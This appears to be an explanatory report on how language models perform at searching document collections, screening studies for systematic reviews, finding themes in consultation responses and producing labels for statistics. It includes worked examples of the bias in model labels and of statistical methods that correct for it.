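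The embedding result is the weakest part of the study. The embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, is small, and a larger one might have done much better. The test also favored methods that match exact words, such as BM25, because the decoys had similar meanings but wrong facts and the questions often repeated the documents' wording. When Wang and colleagues reworded about 150 questions and tested them on the smallest collection, embedding search scored 51.8, BM25 63.9 and the raw-file agent 73.3. They did not test the reworded questions on large collections, and they did not test hybrid search at all. The reader model is also small, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the agent's freedom.

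### Plain text matching against embeddings

In May 2026, two groups tested whether agents need embeddings. Both gave their agents grep, a decades-old command that finds every line containing a string or pattern.

Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that has since been superseded, on 830 difficult questions about a collection of 100,000 documents. It answered 69.0% correctly when it searched with embeddings, at a cost of $1,440, and 80.0% when it searched with grep and similar commands, at a cost of $1,016. Part of the difference may come from the software around the model, since the grep version ran in Claude Code and the embedding version did not.

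Grep let the model go straight to the relevant lines of a document and use a name it found there in its next search. Finding more documents does not explain the gain. Of the 176 questions that only the grep agent answered correctly, the embedding agent had retrieved at least one relevant document for 142 and every relevant document for 59. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the grep agent found fewer of the relevant documents than the embedding agent (28.0% against 56.7%) but answered more of a sample of 100 questions correctly (73% against 45%).

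GPT-5.4 nano did worst with BM25 in this test, at 32%, although BM25 beat embeddings in the company archive. The questions in this collection describe their subjects indirectly. One asks for a mathematician identified by the year of a doctorate, a fellowship, two co-authors and an award. A query copied from such a question shares few words with the right document.

The grep agent also got worse as the collection grew. When Li and colleagues added unrelated documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points at 200,000 documents and reached 37.5% at 400,000, where 20 runs hit the limit on tool use. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) addresses this by using embeddings to decide the order in which grep searches the files. With GPT-5.4 mini and a million documents, this agent answered 79 of 100 questions correctly, while an agent that used BM25 to select documents and then searched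 within them answered 69. Agents that search large collections seem to need some ranking of the whole collection, which either embeddings or BM25 can provide.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went straight into the prompt, grep beat embeddings in all ten combinations of model and software. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' own software and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the software wrote results to a file that the model had to open, GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, and embeddings won in five of the ten combinations. The researchers, who work for PwC, conclude that the software matters about as much as the search method.

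These results need some caution. The researchers' own software started every run with 15 passages from an embedding search, so its "grep-only" runs also used embeddings. Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in a second, on what appear to be the same questions and settings. The researchers do not explain this difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between grep and embeddings.

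### Should search return an answer?

In 2021, Donald Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the search index with a language model that would answer questions as an expert would. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender objected in *Situating Search*, published in 2022. They argued that a generated answer is hard to verify because it hides where its information came from. They also argued that a system that goes straight to an answer takes away what people learn by searching. Someone who compares several documents can see that the sources disagree, realise that they asked the wrong question, or find something useful that they weren't looking for.

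The usual reply is that retrieval-augmented generation keeps the index. The model writes its answer from passages the search returned and cites them, so readers can check the answer. This resolves the first objection only if the citations are right and the model reports when the passages don't contain the answer. To test citations, the PDF study compared the pages each system cited with the pages people had marked as necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using BM25 as a tool, had an F1 of 79.1%, compared with 79.3% for people.

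Models are less reliable at reporting that an answer is missing. Zeng and colleagues took 1,200 questions and deleted the passages that supported the answers. An agent using hybrid search gave a wrong, unsupported answer to 12.8% of the questions. An agent that wrote keyword queries did so for 8.3%, perhaps because a keyword search can return nothing, while an embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however irrelevant.

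The reply does not answer Shah and Bender's point about what people learn by searching, and generated answers can also make missing documents harder to notice. Blair and Maron's lawyers read what STAIRS returned and still greatly overestimated how much they had found. A manager who reads one paragraph based on five letters has even less information to judge by. In Wang and colleagues' study, BM25 with five passages scored 27 on questions that tested completeness at 42,587 documents, and the raw-file agent scored 56. A generated answer with a link is probably an improvement for someone who wants a phone number, but it is a poor substitute for a list when someone needs every relevant document. Lawyers in that position often use technology-assisted review, in which a trained classifier sorts the collection.

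### Forming queries and judging results

In the PDF study, people and agents used the same BM25 search tool to answer the same 500 questions. The people and the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro (a model Google has since replaced), each answered 82.2% correctly. People who received the right pages at the start answered 99.4% correctly, so searching caused almost all of the other people's errors.

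The people correctly answered 54 questions that the agent missed, and the agent correctly answered 53 that the people missed. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had one would have given about 93% accuracy. The people were much better at choosing their first query. After it, they could answer about half of the questions, while Gemini could answer about 12%. Gemini caught up by searching repeatedly. Agents that changed their wording more after a failed search also tended to be more accurate, though stronger models may simply be better at both rewording and answering.

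Letting a model search repeatedly can matter more than which index it uses. GPT-5 answered 49.6% of the questions when OpenAI's file-search service retrieved passages for it once, and 77.7% when it could write its own BM25 queries. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, fell from 71.8% with Google's service to 58.5% with BM25 queries, so a model has to be good at searching to benefit.

Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly by giving agents a tool much like the one Blair and Maron's paralegals used. The model could write queries with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases, and BM25 ranked the matches. On a collection the size of Wikipedia, the agent with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus answered 71.7% of questions correctly, and the same model with hybrid search answered 71.6%. Building the keyword index took 1.3 hours, compared with 52 hours for the hybrid one. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the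 keyword agent was about three points behind hybrid search. Removing AND, OR and NOT lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, so most of the agent's success came from choosing good words, reading the results and trying again.

Language models have therefore improved search mainly by writing better queries and judging the results, and much less by replacing the index. The hospital could keep a BM25 index, which takes little computing power to build, and have a model search for "slipped", "lost her footing" and "found on the floor" without anyone listing these phrases. To find out what the model still misses, staff could read letters that nearly matched its queries, as Blair and Maron did.

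The hospital has only 10,000 letters, so it could also skip the search and have a strong language model check every letter for falls. At about 0.2 cents a letter, this would cost around $22. At the same price, checking every document in the archive that Wang and colleagues used would cost about $1,100 per question, so a collection of that size still needs an index.

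## Can a language model read a whole collection and report what it says?

Some questions depend on every document in a collection, so a search that returns only a few documents can't answer them. Suppose the hospital wants to know which department gets the most complaints about falls. If 200 letters are about falls and the search passes 20 of them to a language model, the model gets a tenth of the evidence. Those 20 aren't a fair sample either, because the search picks the letters that best match the query. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a folder of CVs and the question "Who is the youngest candidate?". A system that misses one CV may name the wrong person.

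In *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 CVs. Every question required counting, ranking or finding the highest or lowest value. The best existing retrieval method had an F1 of 1.51 out of 100. Their own method, which filters whole documents and leaves the counting to code, reached 6.63 with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. Both scores are too low for practical use. The limit on how many passages the model receives can't be the only cause of the low scores, since 18% of the questions needed just two to five CVs.

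### Everything in one prompt

If the collection is small enough, a program can put all of it in the prompt without searching it first. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by stringing together short texts from ten classification datasets and asking, for example, which label was most common. The texts were easy to label one at a time, but when the combined text reached 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. The researchers traced the failures mainly to finding and combining the information, not to labelling it. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer.

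*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of counting questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 0.72 on documents of 10,000 tokens and 0.48 on documents of 320,000. On a test that mostly involves looking up particular facts, it scored 0.95 at both lengths. The exact counting scores are uncertain because there were only 30 questions at each length, but the gap between looking up and counting is large.

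Sandlund also trained a small model to divide a document among copies of itself, each reading at most 8,000 tokens and passing its tally to another copy. At 320,000 tokens it scored 0.47, level with GPT-5.4. Mistakes in labelling and in merging the tallies added up as the documents grew. Ordinary code would avoid the merging mistakes. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve their artificial questions by having a model label each text separately and then counting the labels. They kept the single-prompt test because people upload large files and ask questions about them.

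### One record per document

In a system built by Koshorek and colleagues, a model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions, proposes a schema, and then fills in one record for every document. The records go into a database. When a user asks a question, the model translates it into a database query, and the database does the counting. The system did substantially better than embedding search, and better than filling the prompt with as much of the collection as would fit.

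For the hospital, each record might say whether the letter is about a fall and which department it concerns. Suppose the model catches 95% of the letters about falls and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be a good result. The counts for two departments could look like this:

| Department | Letters | Really about falls | Found by the model | Wrongly flagged | Model's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
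| Ward 6 | 500 | 40 | 38 | 5 | 43 |
| Outpatients | 3,000 | 20 | 19 | 30 | 49 |

Ward 6 has twice as many complaints about falls, but Outpatients comes out ahead, because 1% of nearly 3,000 irrelevant letters is more than the 20 relevant ones. Across the whole box, the model would report 288 letters about falls instead of 200. Staff could read all 288 in about 14 hours and remove the 98 false alarms. Finding the ten letters that the model missed would mean reading the other 9,712. (Statistical methods can also correct the total from a hand-labelled sample.)

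Keeping one record for each document can also count the same event more than once, as when a son and a daughter both write about the same fall. Bertsch and colleagues met this problem in transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, where the players discuss one event for many turns, return to it hours later and sometimes revise it. The hospital could solve it by extracting the patient's name and the date and merging records that match, if the letters give both.

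Economists already use language models to analyze collections too large for anyone to read. Stanford's *Faculty use AI to analyze text at unprecedented scale* describes a project in which Antonio Coppola, Matteo Maggiori and two colleagues ran language models over more than 780,000 analyst reports and transcripts of companies' calls with investors. After the American tariff announcements of April 2025, more than 60% of calls by US firms mentioned negative effects. The models also found discussions of trade pressure that a keyword count would have missed because they never used words such as "tariffs" or "sanctions".

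### Systematic reviews

The most closely tested use of this method is in medicine. A systematic review collects every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Researchers search databases, screen the titles and abstracts of thousands of articles, read the promising ones in full, and copy the relevant figures into a table. The final calculation, a meta-analysis, uses ordinary statistics. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, a medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months.

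In 2025 a team led by Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, built a system called otto-SR to do the screening and extraction. According to the project summary, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the articles to plain text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data. All three models came out in early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

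*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports the team's tests of otto-SR. The screening test covered 32,357 articles from five existing reviews, and graduate-level researchers did the same task for comparison. The reference standard was the set of studies that the original reviewers had kept after reading the full texts. otto-SR found 96.7% of them and the researchers found 81.7%. Medical researchers call this measure sensitivity, also known as recall. Specificity, the share of irrelevant articles that a screener rejects, was 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

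The extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The team set the reference standard by checking the original reviewers' figures blind, without assuming either side was correct. otto-SR extracted 93.1% of the data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

How impressive these results are depends on how good the human reviewers were. Cao, in a conference abstract from May 2026, calls the comparison "traditional dual human workflows", in which two people assess each article and then settle their differences. Elicit, a company that sells a competing tool, reports that pairs of human reviewers screening full texts kept 98% of the relevant articles but also 31% of the irrelevant ones. The reviewers in Cao's test let through only about 2% of the irrelevant articles but missed nearly a fifth of the relevant studies. A more lenient team would have found more relevant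 studies. But strictness doesn't explain otto-SR's lead, because it rejected irrelevant articles about as strictly as the people it was compared with and still found more of the relevant ones.

Cao's team then used otto-SR to redo 12 reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews doctors and policymakers rely on. It processed 146,276 articles in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. After two people checked every discrepancy, the new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant. If the original Cochrane teams missed studies, the original teams in the screening test probably did too, so some of the studies that otto-SR seemed to include wrongly in that test may have been eligible.

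Cao equates the two days with about 12 work-years, or a year per review. That is roughly how long an entire review takes, but otto-SR does only part of the job. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes the researcher Justin Clark making this objection when the study first appeared: "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". The team has since added a third task, judging each study's risk of bias, where otto-SR's agreement with the reference standard ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 depending on the checklist. People still have to design the review, search the databases and write up the results.

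Checking also takes time. If otto-SR's specificity was the same on the Cochrane reviews as in the screening test, it let through about 3,000 irrelevant articles along with the 114 eligible ones. At ten minutes each, one person would need 500 hours to read them. Either the system let through fewer irrelevant articles than that, or the two-day figure excludes most of the human work.

otto-SR also screens only the articles that the users upload. Margaret Foster, a librarian at Texas A&M University, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched", although the tools can't reach all the databases. Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the tests, because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not publicly released the system as of 2026.

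### A consultancy's two-year test

In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues at Bridge Medical Consulting in London came to a more cautious conclusion. Over two years, they compared models with reviews that people had already completed, covering 20,594 abstracts, 2,066 full texts and 51,352 extracted data points. They used GPT-4 and fine-tuned encoders for abstracts in 2023, GPT-4 Turbo for full texts in 2024 and o3-mini for extraction in early 2025, so the screening results in particular are old.

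When screening abstracts, the models found 89% to 98% of the studies included in the finished review and rejected 68% to 89% of the irrelevant ones. In a review with 10,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, they would miss 2 to 11 relevant studies and leave roughly 1,100 to 3,200 irrelevant abstracts for people to sort.

On full texts, sensitivity was at least 99%, but specificity was only 6% to 22%. The researchers had set up the model to keep anything doubtful, so it removed almost nothing. If 25 of 100 full texts were irrelevant, the model would discard between one and six of them, and people would still have to read at least 94. Its accuracy of 75% to 93% looks good only because most articles that reach this stage are relevant, and a program that kept every article would have scored nearly as well.

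The firm's estimates of the time per item, based on its own records, show the effect on the workload:

| Stage | Person alone | Model, including setup and human checking |
|---|---|---|
| One abstract | 2 minutes | about 1 minute |
| One full text | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Data from one study | 3 hours | 70 minutes |

For full-text screening, the model was at best a second reader that rarely missed anything. It cut the time spent on abstracts by about half and on extraction by about 60%. It extracted 85% to 98% of the required data, with a median of 92%, and the values it extracted matched the human ones 98% to 100% of the time.

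These figures are hard to reconcile with Cao's. If trained people got a fifth of the data points wrong, a model could match them 98% of the time only by making the same mistakes. Bridge's reference data came from finished reviews, which people had probably checked more than once. Its accuracy figure also excludes omissions, which are measured separately as completeness, so a study that counted each missing value as an error would report a lower accuracy for the same output.

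The gaps matter because the model left out more from studies with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. A meta-analysis that loses non-significant findings will tend to overstate how well a treatment works, even if every number in it is correct. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found the same pattern of high precision and poor recall in three other models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini). Prompts tailored to each task raised recall by up to 15%.

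When a model discards more articles, it usually loses more of the relevant ones. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on abstracts from five reviews. Qwen 2.5 saved the most screening work, 76% to 99%, but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Llama 3.1 saved 62% to 97% and found 90% to 100%. One review had only 20 eligible studies, so finding 90% of them would mean missing two.

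Kharawala and colleagues conclude that models can assist experts but can't yet work as an "independent agent". In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), four bodies that set standards for reviews similarly hold the human reviewers responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI. Flemyng, who works for Cochrane, told The New Republic that the evidence doesn't support a "blanket roll-out" of any tool, and that teams should validate a tool on their own review before using it.

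### Themes in public consultations

A review team decides what to extract before it starts, but someone analyzing survey answers often doesn't know what people have written about, so the program has to find the themes as well as count them. The UK government has this problem with its public consultations. It runs about 600 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses.

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to identify themes in consultation responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), who work for the incubator, tested it on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult used a form of topic modelling on all the answers to each question to produce a long list of themes, then condensed it into a short list. A language model, which the researchers don't name, then assigned themes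 from the short list to each answer.

People checked both steps. Four Scottish Government experts read the proposed themes, the long list and some sample answers, and asked for themes to be merged, split or reworded. For example, they had the theme "all protected characteristics" split into one for each characteristic. The first draft pleasantly surprised them, but the process took several rounds, was exhausting, and wouldn't be sustainable for future consultations. Six experts then divided up the answers. They looked at every one with Consult's themes already ticked on the screen, and corrected the ticks.

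Reviewers correcting Consult's choice of themes changed nothing for 60% of the answers, and the average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier, unpublished test, two human reviewers had chosen exactly the same themes for 62% of answers, with an F1 of 0.81. Makinson and colleagues infer that Consult differs from a reviewer about as much as two reviewers differ from each other. This comparison probably favors Consult, because a person correcting a completed form is likely to accept borderline choices they wouldn't have made on a blank one. If the two earlier reviewers worked without seeing suggestions, their 62% was harder to achieve.

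The researchers care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, since policymakers mainly want to know what people raised most often. On average, a theme's rank changed by about one place or less when the experts corrected the labels. These are the top three themes for the question that they use as an illustration:

| Theme | Consult's count | Experts' count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
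| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

Both lists have the same top three themes, but A and B are swapped, so Consult ranked the wrong theme first. The errors were concentrated in a few themes, and more than half of the ticks the experts removed on this question were for theme A, which suggests that its description was too broad. Someone checking 50 of the answers under A could have caught this early and reworded the description.

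Reviewing an answer took a median of 23 seconds. At that rate, a consultation with 100,000 responses would take about 640 hours per question. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's page about the tool, estimates that consultation analysis costs £20 million a year and reports that early tests put Consult at 400 times cheaper. A saving of that size is possible only if people stop checking every answer. The experts wanted to stop checking them all, but they didn't yet trust the output enough.

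### Rare views and missing themes

The experts added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly added them. It did worst with reasons that weren't on the list. Consult labelled such answers "Other" 47 times, while the experts did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the experts added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. People with unusual arguments could therefore appear in the results as having given none.

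The 793 figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the experts sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or by mistake after overlooking a listed theme. When they reviewed these answers, they found that the original long list had covered most of them. Consult had identified the rare views, but they were lost when Consult and the experts shortened the list. The experts later said they should have changed the original themes less.

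People working by hand also lose rare views, because they usually draw up the list of themes from a subset of the responses. If 20 of the hospital's 10,000 letters mention a particular danger, a random sample of 500 letters has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A program that reads every letter avoids this problem unless someone later merges the 20 letters into a larger theme.

People can also agree with a list of themes without checking whether it is complete. The Scottish experts judged a list that Consult had already written, and the differences were larger in studies where people drew up their own list first. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the two approaches on feedback about a virtual-reality training programme. The researchers found nine themes. GPT-4o, now obsolete, found six in each of two attempts, and a third of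 the human themes were missing from both. The researchers paid more attention to emotional distress and personal circumstances, and the model to systems and procedures. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of people's reactions to a robot, the researchers had a theme called "power dynamics". The model spread the same remarks almost evenly over three other themes, so someone who read only its list would not have learned that power was an issue. Two teams of people would also produce different lists, neither of them the correct one, but a hospital that wants to hear about distress should add that theme to the list itself.

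Free-form summaries are the hardest output to check. Suppose a model reads the whole box of letters and writes that patients were mostly happy with the nursing but that some were worried about discharge. To find out whether "some" means 30 letters or 3,000, someone would have to read them again. Bertsch and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason for testing models on counts instead of summaries. Summaries of a table are easier to check because a reviewer can compare each sentence with the table. Kharawala and colleagues had a model write nine summaries of tables of study results, and senior staff rated all but one of them good or medium.

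The hospital can make its summary checkable by having the model label every letter by theme, then writing the summary from the counts and listing the letters behind each count. Staff can then find wrong labels by reading a sample of letters from each theme. To look for missing themes, they should start with the letters that got no theme or only a vague one, though this won't find everything. At least two-thirds of the answers to which the Scottish experts added "Other" had not been labelled "No Reason Given", so checking only the answers with that label would have missed them.

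## Can statistics be built on labels that a language model assigned?

Once a model has labelled all its letters, the hospital will want to compare groups of them, for example to see whether patients complain about rudeness more at one site than at another, or more this year than last. Even if the model labels more than nine letters in ten correctly, its mistakes can distort these comparisons, because they cancel out only if they are unrelated to the groups being compared.

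Suppose two sites, North and South, each received 5,000 letters, and 20% of the letters at each site are about rudeness. The model catches 90% of these at both sites, but it also wrongly flags 4% of the other letters at North and 8% at South, perhaps because people write more bluntly there. It labels 94.8% of North's letters and 91.6% of South's correctly, yet it flags 21.2% of all letters at North and 24.4% at South as being about rudeness. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tries, far below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even though the true rates are equal. With ten times as many letters, the false difference would look even more certain.

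Errors that occur equally often in both groups distort the comparison less. If the model caught 90% of the rudeness letters and wrongly flagged 6% of the others at both sites, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 10 × (0.90 − 0.06) = 8.4 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues simulated the problem for regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with labels that were 90% accurate, the intervals contained it only 40% of the time.

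### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. People had already labelled the texts, and the researchers had 18 models label them again with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another (Conservative and Labour manifestos, for example). They ran every test with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

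| Source of labels | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Found the opposite difference | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The combined risk averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and the error rate for those where they didn't. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, barely better than random labelling. Of the two Llama models, the larger missed far fewer real differences, but both found false ones about five times as often as a 5% test should. Random labels rarely produced false differences because their errors were unrelated to the groups.

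Some of these errors involve results close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with model labels, Baumann and colleagues count a false positive. For hypotheses near the 0.05 threshold, the false positive rate approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and the researchers report that their estimates barely changed when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They had also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which should have made labelling easier for the models.

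High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 93% had a 50% combined risk of wrong conclusions. The risk was also unrelated to how well human labellers agreed with each other. Even when the models correctly detected a difference and its direction, their estimates of its size were off by 41% to 77% on average.

The researchers then looked for what predicts a wrong conclusion. The kind of prompt accounted for under 1% of the variance they could explain, which was only 15% of the total. No style of prompt was reliably safe, but wording may still affect the conclusions. The analysis described prompts only by how detailed they were and whether they included examples. When a better prompt improved accuracy, the analysis counted the gain as an effect of accuracy rather than of the prompt.

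Someone who tries enough models and prompts can get almost any result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that result from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended them. The 18 models and at least five prompts gave 90 or more combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Any method with that many settings is open to abuse, but abuse is easier here because trying a new prompt takes almost no effort.

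The usual protection against p-hacking is to publish the choice of model and prompt before seeing any results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes also committing to run the analysis on the next model released, since nobody can tune a prompt for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### A hundred labels from people

Baumann and colleagues also claim that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 model labels. The claim is only about false positives, and the 100,000 figure is rhetorical, since no task used more than 10,000 texts. Tests on 100 human labels produced false positives about 10% of the time, while tests that used uncorrected model labels, even with some human labels mixed in, produced them 30% to 38% of the time.

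The test accounts for the imprecision of a small random sample. If the hospital hand-labels 50 letters from each site, the margin of error on the gap is about 16 points. When there is no real gap, the test will still find one about one time in 20. Using model labels for all 10,000 letters reduces the margin to 1.6 points, but the model's errors bias the estimate, and adding more labels doesn't reduce that bias.

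With so few labels, real differences often go unnoticed. If rudeness appeared in 20% of letters at one site and 30% at the other, a test on 100 letters would miss the gap about four times in five. Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels brought the combined risk down to about 20%, lower than any method that used model labels. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the researchers drew them from the same set that defined the right answers, so none could be counted as wrong.

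### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) ran a smaller test with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, and open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They used each model with and without examples, for ten set-ups in total. One task was to label about 2,900 tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil. According to the hand labels, Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. The labels from all ten set-ups showed the opposite, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

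Combining the models by majority vote would probably not have helped, because they often made the same mistakes. Across pairs of the five best set-ups, an average of 52% of the tweets that either one mislabelled were mislabelled by both, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, came close to the hand-labelled result, but it had learned from roughly 2,600 hand labels, and someone with that many could have analysed them directly. The results were less alarming on two other datasets, about threats in news articles and attacks in political advertisements. The best models nearly matched the hand labels there, while others overstated or understated the effect.

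Economists have found the same problem. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate the same work tasks for exposure to language models. The average rating differed 3.6-fold between models. One county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive, though not significant, with another's. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who changes models halfway through a project may reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis, because some models tend to give lenient labels and others neutral ones.

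### Correcting the total

A random sample of hand labels can show how far off the model is, and the researcher can then subtract the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. For a simple share, with yes as 1 and no as 0, it is

corrected share = mean of the model's labels on all documents + mean of (human label − model label) on the sample

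Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose a model marks 30% of 50,000 documents as positive, and people label a random sample of 500. In the sample, the model marks 50 documents (10%) positive that people mark negative, and 20 (4%) negative that people mark positive. If positive counts as 1 and negative as 0, the human label minus the model's is −1 for the 50 documents, +1 for the 20 and 0 for the rest. The average difference is −30/500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

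The model labelled every document, so only the 6-point correction depends on the sample. The variance of the differences is 0.14 − 0.06², or 0.1364, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1364 / 500), or 3.2 points. The 500 hand labels alone would also give an estimate of 24% if the model marked 30% of the sample positive, but the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 3.7 points. Adding the 50,000 model labels therefore narrowed the margin as much as about 170 extra hand labels would have. Without correction, the model's labels would have given an estimate of 30%, with a margin of 0.4 points.

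The gain is small because the margin depends on how often the model and the people disagree, and here they disagreed on 14% of documents. With errors of 1% in each direction, the margin would be 1.2 points, which would take about 4,500 hand labels to match. With errors of 10% in each direction, the margin would be 3.9 points, wider than if the model's labels were ignored.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) prevents this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. In the example this is 0.128 / 0.21, or 0.61, which narrows the margin from 3.2 to 2.8 points.

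Totals for rare categories are harder to estimate. The hospital's model reported 288 letters about falls when there were 200. It disagrees with staff on about 1% of letters, so a random sample of 500 would contain five or six disagreements. The corrected total would be about 200, with a margin of error of roughly 90 letters. An estimate from the 500 hand labels alone would have a margin of about 120.

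### Correcting a comparison

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the correction to regression. It gives each document an adjusted label and runs the regression on those. Most documents keep the model's label. If people label one document in 100, each of those documents stands for 100, so its adjusted label is the model's label plus 100 times the difference between the human and model labels. A document that the model wrongly marked positive gets 1 − 100, or −99. These values look absurd for single documents, but in the example they add up to 15,000 − 5,000 + 2,000 = 12,000, which is 24% of 50,000. (The full method starts from the prediction of a small model trained on the hand-labelled documents, instead of the raw label.)

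This removes the false gap between the two hospital sites because the correction happens within each site. If staff label 250 letters from each, the estimated gap will be zero on average, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, compared with 7 points using the hand labels alone.

The method is guaranteed to work however biased the model is, provided that the researcher randomly selects the documents that people label and knows each document's chance of selection. That chance can vary, so staff may sample more heavily from the letters that the model flagged, but it can never be zero. The guarantee is lost if staff instead label the most recent letters or the ones that look difficult.

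In the tweet study, the correction brought every model's estimate to within about two percentage points of the hand-labelled result, but the estimates were still imprecise. When people had labelled 10% of the tweets, the 95% interval was 25 points wide with the hand labels alone, 30 with the best model's labels added and 46 with the worst's. Adding labels from a weighted combination of three open models only matched the width from hand labels alone, so the model labels did not improve precision on this task.

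In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had better results with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model for the probability of every category, then compared estimates based on those probabilities with estimates based on only the most likely category. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to estimate differences between groups.

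| Method | Hate speech (300 hand labels) | Types of protest (450 hand labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model's categories, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Model's categories, simple correction | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| Model's probabilities, simple correction | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Model's probabilities, design-based supervised learning | 4.66 | 4.09 |

Using probabilities and the more elaborate correction reduced the error by 8% to 21% compared with hand labels alone, across all three models and all three datasets. Asking for probabilities requires almost nothing extra, so it is worth doing.

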